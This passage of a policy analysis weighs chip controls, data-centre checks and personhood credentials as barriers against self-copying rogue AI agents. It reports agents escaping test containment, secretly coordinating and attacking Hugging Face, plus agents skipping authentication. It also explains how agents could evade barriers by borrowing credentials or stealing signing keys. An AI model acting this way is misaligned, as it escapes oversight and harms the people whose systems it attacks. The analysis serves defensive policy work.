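*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more general security system for AI chips, known as FlexHEG. A second processor, the *guarantee processor*, would monitor the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip and enforce a set of rules. Both would sit inside a sealed enclosure. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the system would wipe its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip.

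The system is flexible because its rules aren't fixed when the chip is made. The rules could limit how much computation the chip performs or require a record of how a model was trained. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that different parties could set them, from the chip's owner to a group of governments acting together.

The most useful rule against a rogue agent might be one that the chips' owner sets. A company could configure its chips to run only programs it has signed, so that a copy of the agent wouldn't start. The agent would then have to steal the company's signing key or hide inside an approved program. Companies might well want this rule for ordinary security reasons, so it would need less political agreement than a government-controlled switch.

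FlexHEG is still a research proposal. A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers versions for new chips, hardware retrofits and software changes. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

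### Thresholds count training, but replication needs inference

Most thresholds in compute governance are based on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it before anyone uses the model. But an agent that copies itself uses a model that is already trained.

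Running one copy of a model takes far less computation than the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes, so a model with 27 billion parameters would use about 54 billion operations per token. At 1,000 tokens a second, one copy would take nearly 6,000 years to reach the threshold. A much lower threshold that also counted inference would catch ordinary users, as identity checks on small rentals would.

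Sastry and colleagues treat the difficulty of detecting copies as a reason to regulate training. If nobody can reliably find a model's copies later, it makes sense to check the model during training, when its developer still needs a large and conspicuous cluster. This is a strong argument for checking future models, but such checks can't stop the spread of open-weight models that people can already download. Developers can also get around a training threshold through *distillation*, by training a large model they never release and using its output to train a smaller one.

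The mechanisms themselves vary in how well they apply to inference.

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | Effect on a copy doing only inference |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Proposed | Helps investigators find the owner of a chip they have identified |
| Location verification | In use on some Nvidia chips | Shows where the chip is, but not what it is running |
| Expiring licence | Proposed for AI governance; Intel sells a similar function | Can expose stolen computing time, or stop an identified chip |
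| Networking limit | Proposed | Almost none if the copy runs on a few chips |
| Remote off switch | Proposed, with a detailed design | Can stop an identified chip |
| Flexible guarantees | Proposed | Could block programs that the owner hasn't approved |

Most of the mechanisms that still work for inference can be used only after somebody identifies the chip, so they raise the removal rate only if investigators are finding copies. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a possible exception. The chip would deduct each inference from a licensed budget, cap the budget any licence could grant, and enforce both limits without contacting anyone. This would limit an agent even if nobody knew it was there. However, the budget would have to be large enough for the owner's legitimate work, and an agent on a mostly idle chip could use whatever was left.

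### Old chips, smuggled chips and tampering

Chips already in use will limit these controls for years. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that many of them lack the built-in software needed to add location checks or licences later. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the longer the industry delays introducing these functions, the more chips will lack them. They therefore favour methods that also work on existing chips.

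Supporters can reply that old chips will make up a shrinking share of the total. If the world's AI compute doubled every year, for instance, the chips in use today would provide only one-sixteenth of it after four years, even if nobody threw any away. That is more reassuring about frontier training, which needs a large share of the best chips, than about replication. At two chips per copy, 100,000 old chips could run 50,000 copies, whatever their share of the world's compute.

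The black market creates a similar gap. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors supplying a much larger and more scattered network of resellers, so it is hard to follow every sale. Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers are generally not liable for what happens after resale unless they knew a buyer planned to divert the chips. A registry could show that a chip was missing without showing where it had gone. However, Sastry and colleagues think it would be very hard to make advanced "ghost chips" that never entered the registry, because advanced chip factories are so difficult to build.

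Expiring licences would deal with smuggling more directly, since a smuggled chip would soon lose most of its value. Smuggled chips are also of limited use to an agent unless a human accomplice is willing to install them and supply power and cooling.

The risk of tampering is a serious objection to on-chip controls when the chip's owner is the attacker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides attackers by their resources. Commercial users would mostly look for weaknesses in software. Well-funded groups might extract keys by measuring a chip's power use. States could open chips and alter their circuits, although doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. The paper concludes that imperfect protection is enough if cheating costs most attackers more than complying and if states leave evidence when they cheat.

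A rogue agent would usually be in a weaker position than any of these owners, because it would reach the chip over the internet and couldn't open it. Tamper-proof enclosures would therefore matter mainly against human accomplices. A software flaw is a bigger worry than a physical attack, which has to be repeated on every chip, because one flaw in the licensing software might let an agent bypass the control on every chip of the same type.

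### Who controls the switch

A government that could switch off chips around the world could use this power against political opponents or foreign rivals. Sastry and colleagues warn that oppressive policymakers could misuse even a registry. Because the United States dominates AI chip design, it would probably hold most of the power over remote switches at first, and other countries have good reason to object.

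FlexHEG's designers suggest requiring several governments to approve certain actions, so that no single country could misuse the system. This would protect owners against abuse, but it could also slow the response to a rogue agent. If the agent's copies doubled every three days, their number would quadruple in the six days that governments might take to agree. One compromise would be to let a single authority suspend one chip for a few days, and require joint approval for suspensions that last longer or affect more chips. Slowing chips instead of stopping them would also reduce the harm from mistakes, although it would leave the agent with some computing power.

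The control system would itself be an attractive target. Anyone who stole the licence provider's signing key could issue licences to any chip, and anyone who stopped the provider from issuing renewals could eventually shut down many legitimate machines. A capable rogue agent would have an obvious reason to try to steal the key. The provider could keep the key in specialised secure hardware, or divide it so that several organisations had to cooperate to sign a licence. Chips that report to an outside authority could also leak commercial secrets. Licences reduce this risk because the chip can check them without sending anything out.

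Automatic switches could also do a lot of damage by mistake. *5G CATS* warns that a system that disabled a chip after one failed location check would disable honest chips too, even if 99.9% of honest replies arrived within the time limit. With hourly checks and independent failures, an honest chip's chance of passing all 720 checks in 30 days would be 0.999⁷²⁰, or about 49%, so about half of honest chips would shut down within a month. The paper instead proposes looking at the pattern of failures over a series of checks. Requiring three failures in a row would make false shutdowns extremely rare if failures were independent, but real network failures tend to come in groups. A damaged cable could make every chip in a data centre fail its check at once, so it would be safer to have a person investigate before any chip was switched off.

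## The case for proving that a user is human

Unlike data-centre checks and chip controls, which apply to machines, human verification applies to accounts. An agent will usually need a separate account to earn money, bank it, rent a computer or hire a person, and the business providing each account could require its customers to be human.

Suppose an agent with a downloaded open-weight model tries to support itself by writing software. It must prove that it is human before it can bid for work on a freelance website, open a bank account to receive its pay, or rent machines from a cloud company. It faces the same check on the website where it could hire a person to help, perhaps by collecting a bank card from a post office. The agent could hold money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which it can set up without anyone's permission, but it would still have to find somebody willing to rent it a computer.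 If nobody will, it must steal its compute or rely on an accomplice.

A human check could also make bans last. When a website closes an agent's account today, the agent may return with a new email address. If each person can open only a few accounts, the agent needs another person's help to come back. In the growth model, closing accounts raises *r*, and a limit on new accounts keeps *b* from offsetting that increase.

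*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard version of this idea. Its 32 co-authors, who included researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, were mostly worried about people using AI to run many fake accounts, rather than about agents that copy themselves. They argued that older tests were failing because AI can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, and anyone can collect email addresses and phone numbers in bulk.

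A personhood credential instead relies on AI's inability, as of 2024, to pass as a person in the physical world or to forge advanced cryptography. An agent with money can partly get round the physical requirement by paying somebody to appear in person. An issuer would have to replace its cryptographic methods quickly if a person or an AI found a weakness in them.

### Four things a check can establish

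Debates about human verification often mix up four claims. An agent would need a different kind of help to fake each of them.

| What the check establishes | Example | What a rogue agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| The user is human | A live video selfie | One person, who can pass the check repeatedly |
| The user is a distinct human | A personhood credential | A different person for each account |
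| The user has a particular legal identity | A passport check at a bank | A real or stolen name, which investigators can follow up |
| An AI agent has a responsible owner | An entry in a register of agents | A person or company willing to answer for it |

One person helping an AI agent could pass a selfie check a thousand times to open a thousand accounts. If the website required personhood credentials and allowed one account per credential, opening that many accounts would take a thousand people. But the website's operator still wouldn't know whom to report to the police without also checking legal identity.

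Companies have legal identities too, so having one doesn't prove that a customer is human. Many cloud customers are businesses, so a cloud company can't require each customer to be a person. It could ask an employee to present a credential on the business's behalf, but one account can rent thousands of machines. A limit of one account per person would therefore limit the number of copies only if the cloud company also limited how many machines a new account could rent.

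### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues define the credential by two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody, including the issuer, can use it to trace what its holder does online. One design they sketch would work as follows for an imaginary applicant, Maria.

Maria *enrols* by giving the issuer evidence that a program could not have produced by itself. She might visit an office or use her passport, since getting a passport requires some steps in person.

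The issuer then *checks for duplicates* by comparing her passport number, or a scan of her iris or fingerprint, with those of everyone already enrolled. It can record that somebody has used this passport number without recording which credential that person received.

If the issuer finds no match, it *issues* the credential. Maria's phone creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. She keeps the private key secret, and the issuer lets her add the public key to its list of valid keys.

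When a website checks whether Maria is a person, she proves that she has a private key matching some public key on the list, without revealing which one. She does this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a procedure that convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) gives the example of proving that you are over 18 without revealing your date of birth.

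In a classic illustration, Maria has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green, and she wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Maria can tell every time. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 rounds, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. A credential works on a similar principle, using arithmetic instead of balls.

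The website also needs to *limit reuse*, or Maria could open a hundred accounts. Her phone therefore calculates a pseudonym from her private key and the website's name:

pseudonym = H(private key, website)

H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Maria gets the same pseudonym each time she visits a particular website, so the website can count her accounts. On another website she gets an unrelated pseudonym, so the two websites can't use the pseudonyms to link her accounts. Cryptographers call this kind of number a *nullifier*. Designers of digital cash used similar numbers to stop people from spending the same coin twice.

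Lost credentials can be hard to revoke. If a user loses the phone that holds her key, the issuer should cancel that key before accepting a new one, but an issuer that kept no record of which key was hers can't tell which to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes, or credentials that expire quickly so that a lost one soon stops working. An issuer that replaced credentials too readily would give some people several working ones.

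These privacy rules would also protect a rogue agent that had borrowed Maria's credential. A cloud company that caught the agent could ban Maria's pseudonym from its own service, but it couldn't find out who she is, ask the issuer to cancel her credential or tell other companies which pseudonym to ban. If the agent had ten borrowed credentials, and 50 cloud companies each allowed one account per credential, it could open up to 500 accounts, and each company would have to catch it separately.

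### Who could issue credentials in late 2026

The largest scheme designed to prove personhood is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. A spherical device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises, and World issues a World ID if the person has not enrolled before. World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. By September the total was 16.9 million, according to Eightco (2025), a US company that invests in World, and the goal was 100 million within a year. In July 2026, Eightco (2026) put the total at more than 18 million. Growth had fallen from roughly 800,000 people a month to about 200,000 at most, and World had verified only about one person in 450 worldwide.

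Eightco also reported that more than 39 million people had "joined" World, but over half had not visited an Orb. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) confirmed in October that users still had to visit one to prove they were human. The shortage of Orbs is probably only part of the problem, because Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) said World was struggling to persuade everyday internet users to sign up.

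Governments could reach far more people, since they already keep records of most of their citizens. The European Union gave every member state until 24 December 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds documents such as identity cards and driving licences. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that three of the 27 countries had done so. In early December, a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that he expected a launch in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The wallet will be optional and is mainly meant to help people prove who they are, but an issuer could build a personhood credential on top of it. The Canadian province of British Columbia already issues a similar credential.

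The main weakness of the government route, apart from delay, is that it depends on governments being honest. A government can create identity papers for people who don't exist, and its intelligence service might want matching credentials for them.

Private firms check documents and faces for banks, marketplaces and other businesses. A customer typically photographs an identity card and then takes a selfie or joins a video call. Anyone with a document and a camera can take part, so these checks can cover many more people than World does. They are also the most vulnerable to AI-generated fakes. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI tools could produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a supposed driving licence, and that criminals could buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. Reading the signed data on a passport's chip is much safer than checking a photo of the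 passport, but many identity cards have no such chip. A firm can generally spot duplicates only among people it has checked itself.

In a *web of trust*, existing members vouch for new ones, so people without documents can join. Proof of Humanity, one such network, had only about 17,000 members in 2022. Vouching is good evidence that a person exists, but it does little to show that she hasn't already joined through another circle of friends. An agent with a few convincing online personas might also persuade members to vouch for it, unless they vouched only for people they had met in person.

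### What a worldwide scheme would add

A website with customers around the world would have to accept credentials from many issuers. If one of those issuers were careless or corrupt, agents could get all their credentials from it. A worldwide scheme could limit each person to one credential, include people whose governments offer none, and give websites a single system to check.

But checking for duplicates gets harder as a scheme grows. If a biometric system wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*, and these errors are independent, a new applicant's chance of matching at least one of N people already enrolled is

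1 − (1 − f)^N

If *f* were one in a billion, a system with 18 million people enrolled would wrongly flag 1.8% of new applicants as duplicates. With 8 billion enrolled, it would flag almost every new applicant. Even if *f* were one in a trillion, a system of that size would wrongly flag about 0.8% of new applicants, and staff would have to separate these honest people from those trying to enrol twice.

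Common standards for national credentials might achieve much of the benefit without one huge database. If every country issued credentials only to its legal residents, a website could accept them all and still rarely allow anyone more than two or three accounts, because few people are legal residents of several countries. Adler and colleagues suggest that an international body could coordinate these schemes, much as a United Nations agency sets standards for biometric passports. Websites could then reject credentials from a country that broke the rules, although this would also harm its honest residents.

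### Lending, selling and stealing credentials

A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that they are using the account now. The holder could open an account and hand it to an agent, sell their private key, or have it stolen. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people use their credentials to verify accounts for bots, if websites don't limit how often each credential can be used. People already solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each. One estimate put the underground market for registering accounts at between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

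Price alone would probably not stop an agent that was earning money. A borrowed credential costing $100 (a made-up figure) would add only 2–3% to the first month's rent on the two H100 chips in the earlier example. The scarcity of credentials should matter more. Adler and colleagues argue that people who can have only one credential will be reluctant to sell it, and this is convincing for services the seller wants to use. But Maria has a separate pseudonym on every website, so if she never rents servers herself, she could lend her credential for use at a cloud company and lose nothing when the company bans it.

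If one in every 1,000 of World's 18 million verified people were willing to sell agents the use of their credentials, agents could borrow 18,000 of them. At the same rate, with five billion people enrolled, they could borrow five million. Wider coverage makes a credential more useful to honest people, but it also gives agents more people to buy from.

Repeated checks make it harder for people to lend their proof of being human. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes a system that World offers for Zoom video calls. It compares the face image from World's Orb with a live selfie and with frames from the call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears and stays active for 24 hours by default, or for up to 30 days if the employer prefers. Thirty days would be far too long against AI agents whose number of copies doubles every three days.

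A cloud company could require a new face check each time a customer rented another machine. This would stop an agent that had bought or stolen a private key and had no further contact with the key's owner, unless the agent could fake the face. A willing accomplice could still do the checks, but the accomplice's time would limit the number of new copies. At one minute per check, one person could approve 480 machines in an eight-hour day, so the company would also need to cap approvals per person.

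### Identifying agents and their owners

Many people want an agent to shop, book travel or write code for them. A website that admitted only humans would turn away these agents as well as rogue ones. In March 2026, according to ForkLog, World released a trial version of AgentKit, which lets people vouch for an agent by delegating their World ID to it. World calls this a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that the agents that can use it include the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

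A website that accepts delegated credentials no longer keeps agents out, but it can limit how many act for one person. If an agent misbehaves, the website can suspend the credential behind it, which leaves all of that person's agents on the site without a valid credential.

Delegation is safer if the agent's authority is narrow and temporary. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes letting account holders withdraw that authority at any time, and having the agent act in the holder's name without becoming the account's owner. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which determines who is responsible for an agent, from delegation, which gives the agent permission to act for a limited time. In one example, Alice lets an agent she owns trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires.

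An agent that copies itself might copy its permission too. Suppose Alice allows her agent to spend $50,000. If a service checked only that each copy had a valid permission, 1,000 copies could spend $50,000 each. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that would prevent this by checking each transaction against a combined limit and then issuing a single-use authorisation. The 1,000 copies could then spend no more than $50,000 in total.

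Several proposals would give each agent an identifier linked to an accountable person or company. But counting agents is harder than counting people. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that an agent's uniqueness would have to depend on its model, its operator and its declared capabilities, but two copies of the same agent could match on all three. It also mentions an evaluation in which agents occasionally agreed to skip authentication. Websites would therefore do better to run these checks in ordinary software than to leave them to the agents.

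A rogue agent has no reason to register itself, so identifiers hinder it only if websites turn away unregistered programs. To do that, websites have to tell those programs from people, and personhood credentials could help. The two schemes therefore work best together, because the agent would then need either a borrowed credential or an owner on record.

If that owner were liable for damage done by their agent's copies, they would probably set tighter limits and revoke permissions sooner. But a victim has to know whom to sue, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential alone doesn't identify anybody. Websites could require a legal name for risky activities such as renting AI chips. Or issuers could keep holders' names secret unless a court ordered them to reveal one, although holders would then have to trust the issuer and the court with their anonymity.

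Liability also does little about an agent whose owner is bankrupt, unknown or dead. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes a deliberately speculative standard under which every agent must have a human owner, who can name an heir. Without a way to verify humans, an agent could name another agent as the heir. Even with verification, "feral" agents could ignore the standard, because nobody can enforce it on an open blockchain. Permissions that expire unless a living person renews them would deal with many ordinary cases, but only on services that check the permissions.

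### Privacy, exclusion and power

Anonymity protects people who would be in danger if they spoke under their own names. Adler and colleagues reply that a personhood credential reveals less than the likely alternative, since websites that can't cope with AI-run accounts may start demanding passports. The cryptography supports this claim. But websites can still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest site could trick users into uploading identity documents by claiming that their credential needs renewing. People who don't understand or trust the system may also keep quiet, however well it protects them.

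Regulators have acted against World in several countries. Torpey reports that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024, after finding that its collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because World had induced people to consent by giving them cryptocurrency. The Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025 for much the same reason. World now keeps the signed Orb image on the user's own phone, and its chief product officer points out that anyone can inspect the project's code.

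The Kenyan and Philippine decisions concern payment, so they might not apply to a scheme that paid nobody to enrol. The Hong Kong decision is a bigger problem for supporters of iris scanning, because it concerns collecting the scans at all. Payment also weakens the barrier, since people who enrol for money are presumably more willing to sell their credentials. World's latest approach, placing Orbs in employers' offices, raises a separate consent problem, because employees may find it hard to refuse.

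A serious objection to any scheme that relies on documents is that it excludes people who don't have them. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Iris scans and vouching could reach some of them. Adler and colleagues also suggest that websites could require credentials only for additional features, leaving the basic service open to everyone. India's Supreme Court has similarly protected access to banking by ruling that banks may not require customers to provide details from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, to open an account.

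An optional check is a much weaker barrier, because a rogue agent can decline it. Adler and colleagues argue that agents with trustworthy owners would volunteer a credential, so websites would become suspicious of agents without one. The same reasoning could apply to human users, but only once most of them had credentials. Suppose 10 of a website's 100,000 accounts belong to rogue agents without credentials. If 90% of honest users present a credential, about one in 1,000 of the remaining accounts belongs to a rogue agent. If only 0.2% do, the proportion is about one in 10,000, the same as if nobody had a credential. Even at 90%, nearly all the accounts under suspicion belong to honest people, some of whom have no identity documents.

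Issuers could also gain great power over who takes part in online life. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a company could favour websites that suited its own business. Torpey points out that one of Altman's companies makes fake video easier to produce while another sells a way to prove that you are human. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open software and a choice of issuers. Axios reports that World is making its protocol open source. This should make abuses easier to spot, but it does not in itself give people another issuer.

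More issuers would mean more credentials for each person. A website that accepted credentials from ten issuers with the same eligibility rules might let one person open ten accounts. A dissident would want many issuers to choose from, while a cloud company trying to keep out rogue agents would want to accept as few as possible.

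## The case against relying on these barriers

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A *botnet* is a network of hijacked devices that somebody controls remotely. Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That period runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right.

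Amodei's main evidence was an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) summarises the findings of METR's investigation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some risked their own test scores to run experiments whose results might help the others. Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a more capable swarm behaving the same way.

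Two groups would advise a government against relying on data-centre checks, human verification and chip controls. One thinks Amodei is wrong about the danger and that existing limits on AI agents are enough. The other thinks he may well be right, but that these barriers would fail or come too late.

### The view that the threat is overstated

In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive. The internet is made up of many separate networks that use different technologies, so a flaw in one make of router doesn't give an attacker control of the others. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice, which Amodei hadn't explained in much detail.

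Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argued that an ordinary botnet exploits vulnerable devices at little continuing expense to its operator, while a swarm of AI agents also needs models and the compute to run them. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can monitor the activity and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, the attackers have to pay for compute. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made a similar argument in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026). He said the most capable models need massive data centres just to run, and very few places in the world could host them.

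Other specialists blame the companies that ran the tests. OpenAI had switched off the agents' safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to find out how well the agents could hack. Vishal Misra of Columbia University called the security of the test environments "extremely lax" and said the agents had done what they were trained to do. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, described the Hugging Face attack as negligence. If he and Misra are right, building better test environments should come before checking the identity of everyone who rents chips.

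Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that people in US cybersecurity policy have been predicting a catastrophic attack for thirty years, and that journalists have treated the predictions as evidence of a threat. This is a good reason not to be impressed that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours that the industry should slow down, but a weaker reason to dismiss the July incident, which actually happened.

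Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" makes software sound like a person. The objection is fair, but it doesn't much affect the case for barriers, because a server's owner has the same problem whether an agent hijacked the server to raise its test score or for some purpose of its own.

### What people who share Amodei's concern answer

Several security specialists who worry about swarms make a weaker claim than Amodei's. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson, of the software company Ivanti, said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions could cause serious disruption.

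The variety of systems on the internet gives little protection against a failure in software that many organisations share. In 2024, one cybersecurity company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. According to Techdirt, an AI agent has already tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

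Lee's argument about cost depends on attackers paying for their compute. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described to Ortutay an agent running on hardware whose owner pays the bill without knowing the agent is there. Such an agent would still need machines that can run its model, and these are far scarcer than machines that can join an ordinary botnet. But a swarm wouldn't have to run a model on every device it hijacked. If 500 copies each ran on two AI chips and each controlled 2,000 routers and cameras, the swarm would control a million devices using only 1,000 AI chips.

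Lee's point would still apply to those 1,000 chips, because people could switch them off. But someone would have to notice what the chips were doing and then act. His point is therefore a better argument for data-centre checks than against them.

Companies can cut off commercial models only while they control the machines that run them. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case where a developer licenses a closed model to another firm, which adapts it and runs it on leased machines. If the resulting agent begins breaking into hospitals and utilities, the developer cannot switch it off. Attackers can also avoid commercial models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has described malicious users switching to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards.

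Thickstun said he would find the fears more realistic if there were evidence that these models could replicate on other systems. Palisade's experiment provides part of that evidence, since its Qwen models needed only one or two AI chips per copy. Thickstun's argument is therefore much more reassuring about copies of the best models than about copies of those just behind them.

Amodei responds to the point about lax tests by saying that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. The Washington think tank CNAS makes the same point in its study *Sovereign Agents*. The study's summary in CNAS's *Featured Reports* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies whose agents escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked companies that nobody had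 asked them to attack.

The sceptics make the stronger case about the *entire* internet, but they are less convincing when they say existing limits are enough. The limit they rely on most is a company's power to cut off its own model, which does not stop an open-weight model running on a stolen machine.

### The argument that the barriers will leak

That gap is where a different kind of sceptic begins. These sceptics accept that agents may spread, and they doubt that barriers would stop them. Their argument has four premises:

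1. The weights of capable models are public, and nobody can recall them.
2. Computers that can run these models are spreading.
3. An agent that steals a machine doesn't need an account.
4. One gap in coverage is enough.

Critics conclude that limits on access to chips, rented computing power and accounts will fail, or will arrive after agents have learned to operate without these resources.

People can download the weights of capable models, and a developer cannot delete every copy. Whether those models are capable enough to copy themselves outside a test is a matter of judgement, because an agent that can exploit a flaw planted by researchers may be much less successful against a company whose security staff are trying to remove it.

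Colgan and colleagues point out that many more places can run a dangerous model than could have trained it, and that these places tend to be smaller and harder to spot. How soon such a model will run well on machines that nobody monitors is uncertain and depends on how quickly costs fall.

Almost by definition, an agent doesn't need an account to use a stolen machine, so human verification and know-your-customer checks can't stop theft. But this objection doesn't apply to an operator that looks for unauthorised jobs, or to a chip that slows down when its licence expires. The argument also depends on there being plenty of suitable machines that agents can steal, which somebody could test by surveying them.

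The claim that one gap is enough is a judgement, and the most doubtful of the four. One gap may let some copies survive, but its size limits how many. Suppose the world had a million AI chips and the barriers worked perfectly on 95% of them. At two chips per copy, the remaining 50,000 chips could support at most 25,000 copies, compared with 500,000 without barriers. This would hardly reassure somebody who thinks that any surviving population will eventually cause a catastrophe, but it's a large improvement if the worry is the scale of the damage. The 25,000 copies could still attack computers anywhere in the world, though, because barriers around chips don't stop messages from crossing borders.

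The objection that barriers will come too late applies most strongly to new chip functions. By the estimate cited earlier, metering built into chips could take up to eight years to become widespread. Even if Amodei's forecast is wrong by several years, metering might arrive after the first dangerous swarm. Rules for cloud companies could come sooner, since these companies already have billing records and can close accounts.

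If all four premises are true, the barriers can't prevent replication indefinitely. They could still be useful, because copies that spread more slowly are easier to remove. The argument is more persuasive as a claim that a government with limited money and political support should put other measures first.

### Protecting weights and repairing devices

One alternative is to protect the weights of models that aren't yet public. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends that governments strengthen security around weights and important algorithms. This would do nothing about models that people can already download, but it could keep the most capable models from replicating and so limit rogue agents to the abilities of the best open-weight model. The benefit would last only until somebody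 published a model of similar ability.

Another option is to repair the devices that agents would break into, which makes it harder for copies to set up more copies. Unlike a check on rented machines, a repair also helps against ordinary criminals, so the money isn't wasted if Amodei's swarm never appears. But the owners who most need repairs are often the slowest to make them. Ortutay notes that a company like Google can strengthen its defences, while schools, hospitals and water treatment systems may need years.

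### Dismantling rogue agents as police dismantle botnets

Police and security companies already have some experience of removing unwanted programs from other people's machines. Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malicious software, infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, according to the US Justice Department. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of the servers that sent it instructions. Infected machines began contacting police servers instead, and in April the German police used this connection to uninstall Emotet.

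Emotet was inactive for about ten months. In November 2021, machines infected with another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it again. By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, had counted about 130,000 newly infected machines in 179 countries. That was about 8% of the earlier figure, although the two counts cover periods of different lengths. One case can't show how often infections return, but TrickBot had also survived Microsoft's attempt to dismantle it in October 2020.

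Police could disable the whole Emotet botnet by seizing the central servers that its infected machines depended on. A rogue agent might not share this weakness, because if each copy can plan and act by itself, there may be nothing equivalent to seize. But Emotet came back because people rebuilt it, whereas an agent without human accomplices would have to recover by itself.

A population of self-copying agents could recover quickly from an incomplete takedown. Suppose investigators remove 99% of the copies in a single operation but leave the flaw that let them spread. If the survivors double every three days, the population returns to its old size in about 20 days. Investigators therefore have to keep removing copies unless someone repairs the flaw.

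These barriers also depend on somebody noticing the agent. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. Officials also have to identify the source of an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that this emerged as a key need in an exercise where participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. An official who mistakes a rogue agent for a foreign government might retaliate against the wrong target while the copies keep spreading.

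Once investigators have found a machine, they may still struggle to stop it. Colgan and colleagues describe escalating responses, from monitoring to cutting off a data centre's electricity. They conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly enough today. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court. Even after the power was cut, backup power might keep the machines running, as it did at data centres in two recent incidents when the grid connection failed. The white paper covers agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

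Removal is harder to rely on without these barriers, because many steps in a takedown would be easier if operators knew their customers and kept lists of running jobs.

### RAND's study of last resorts

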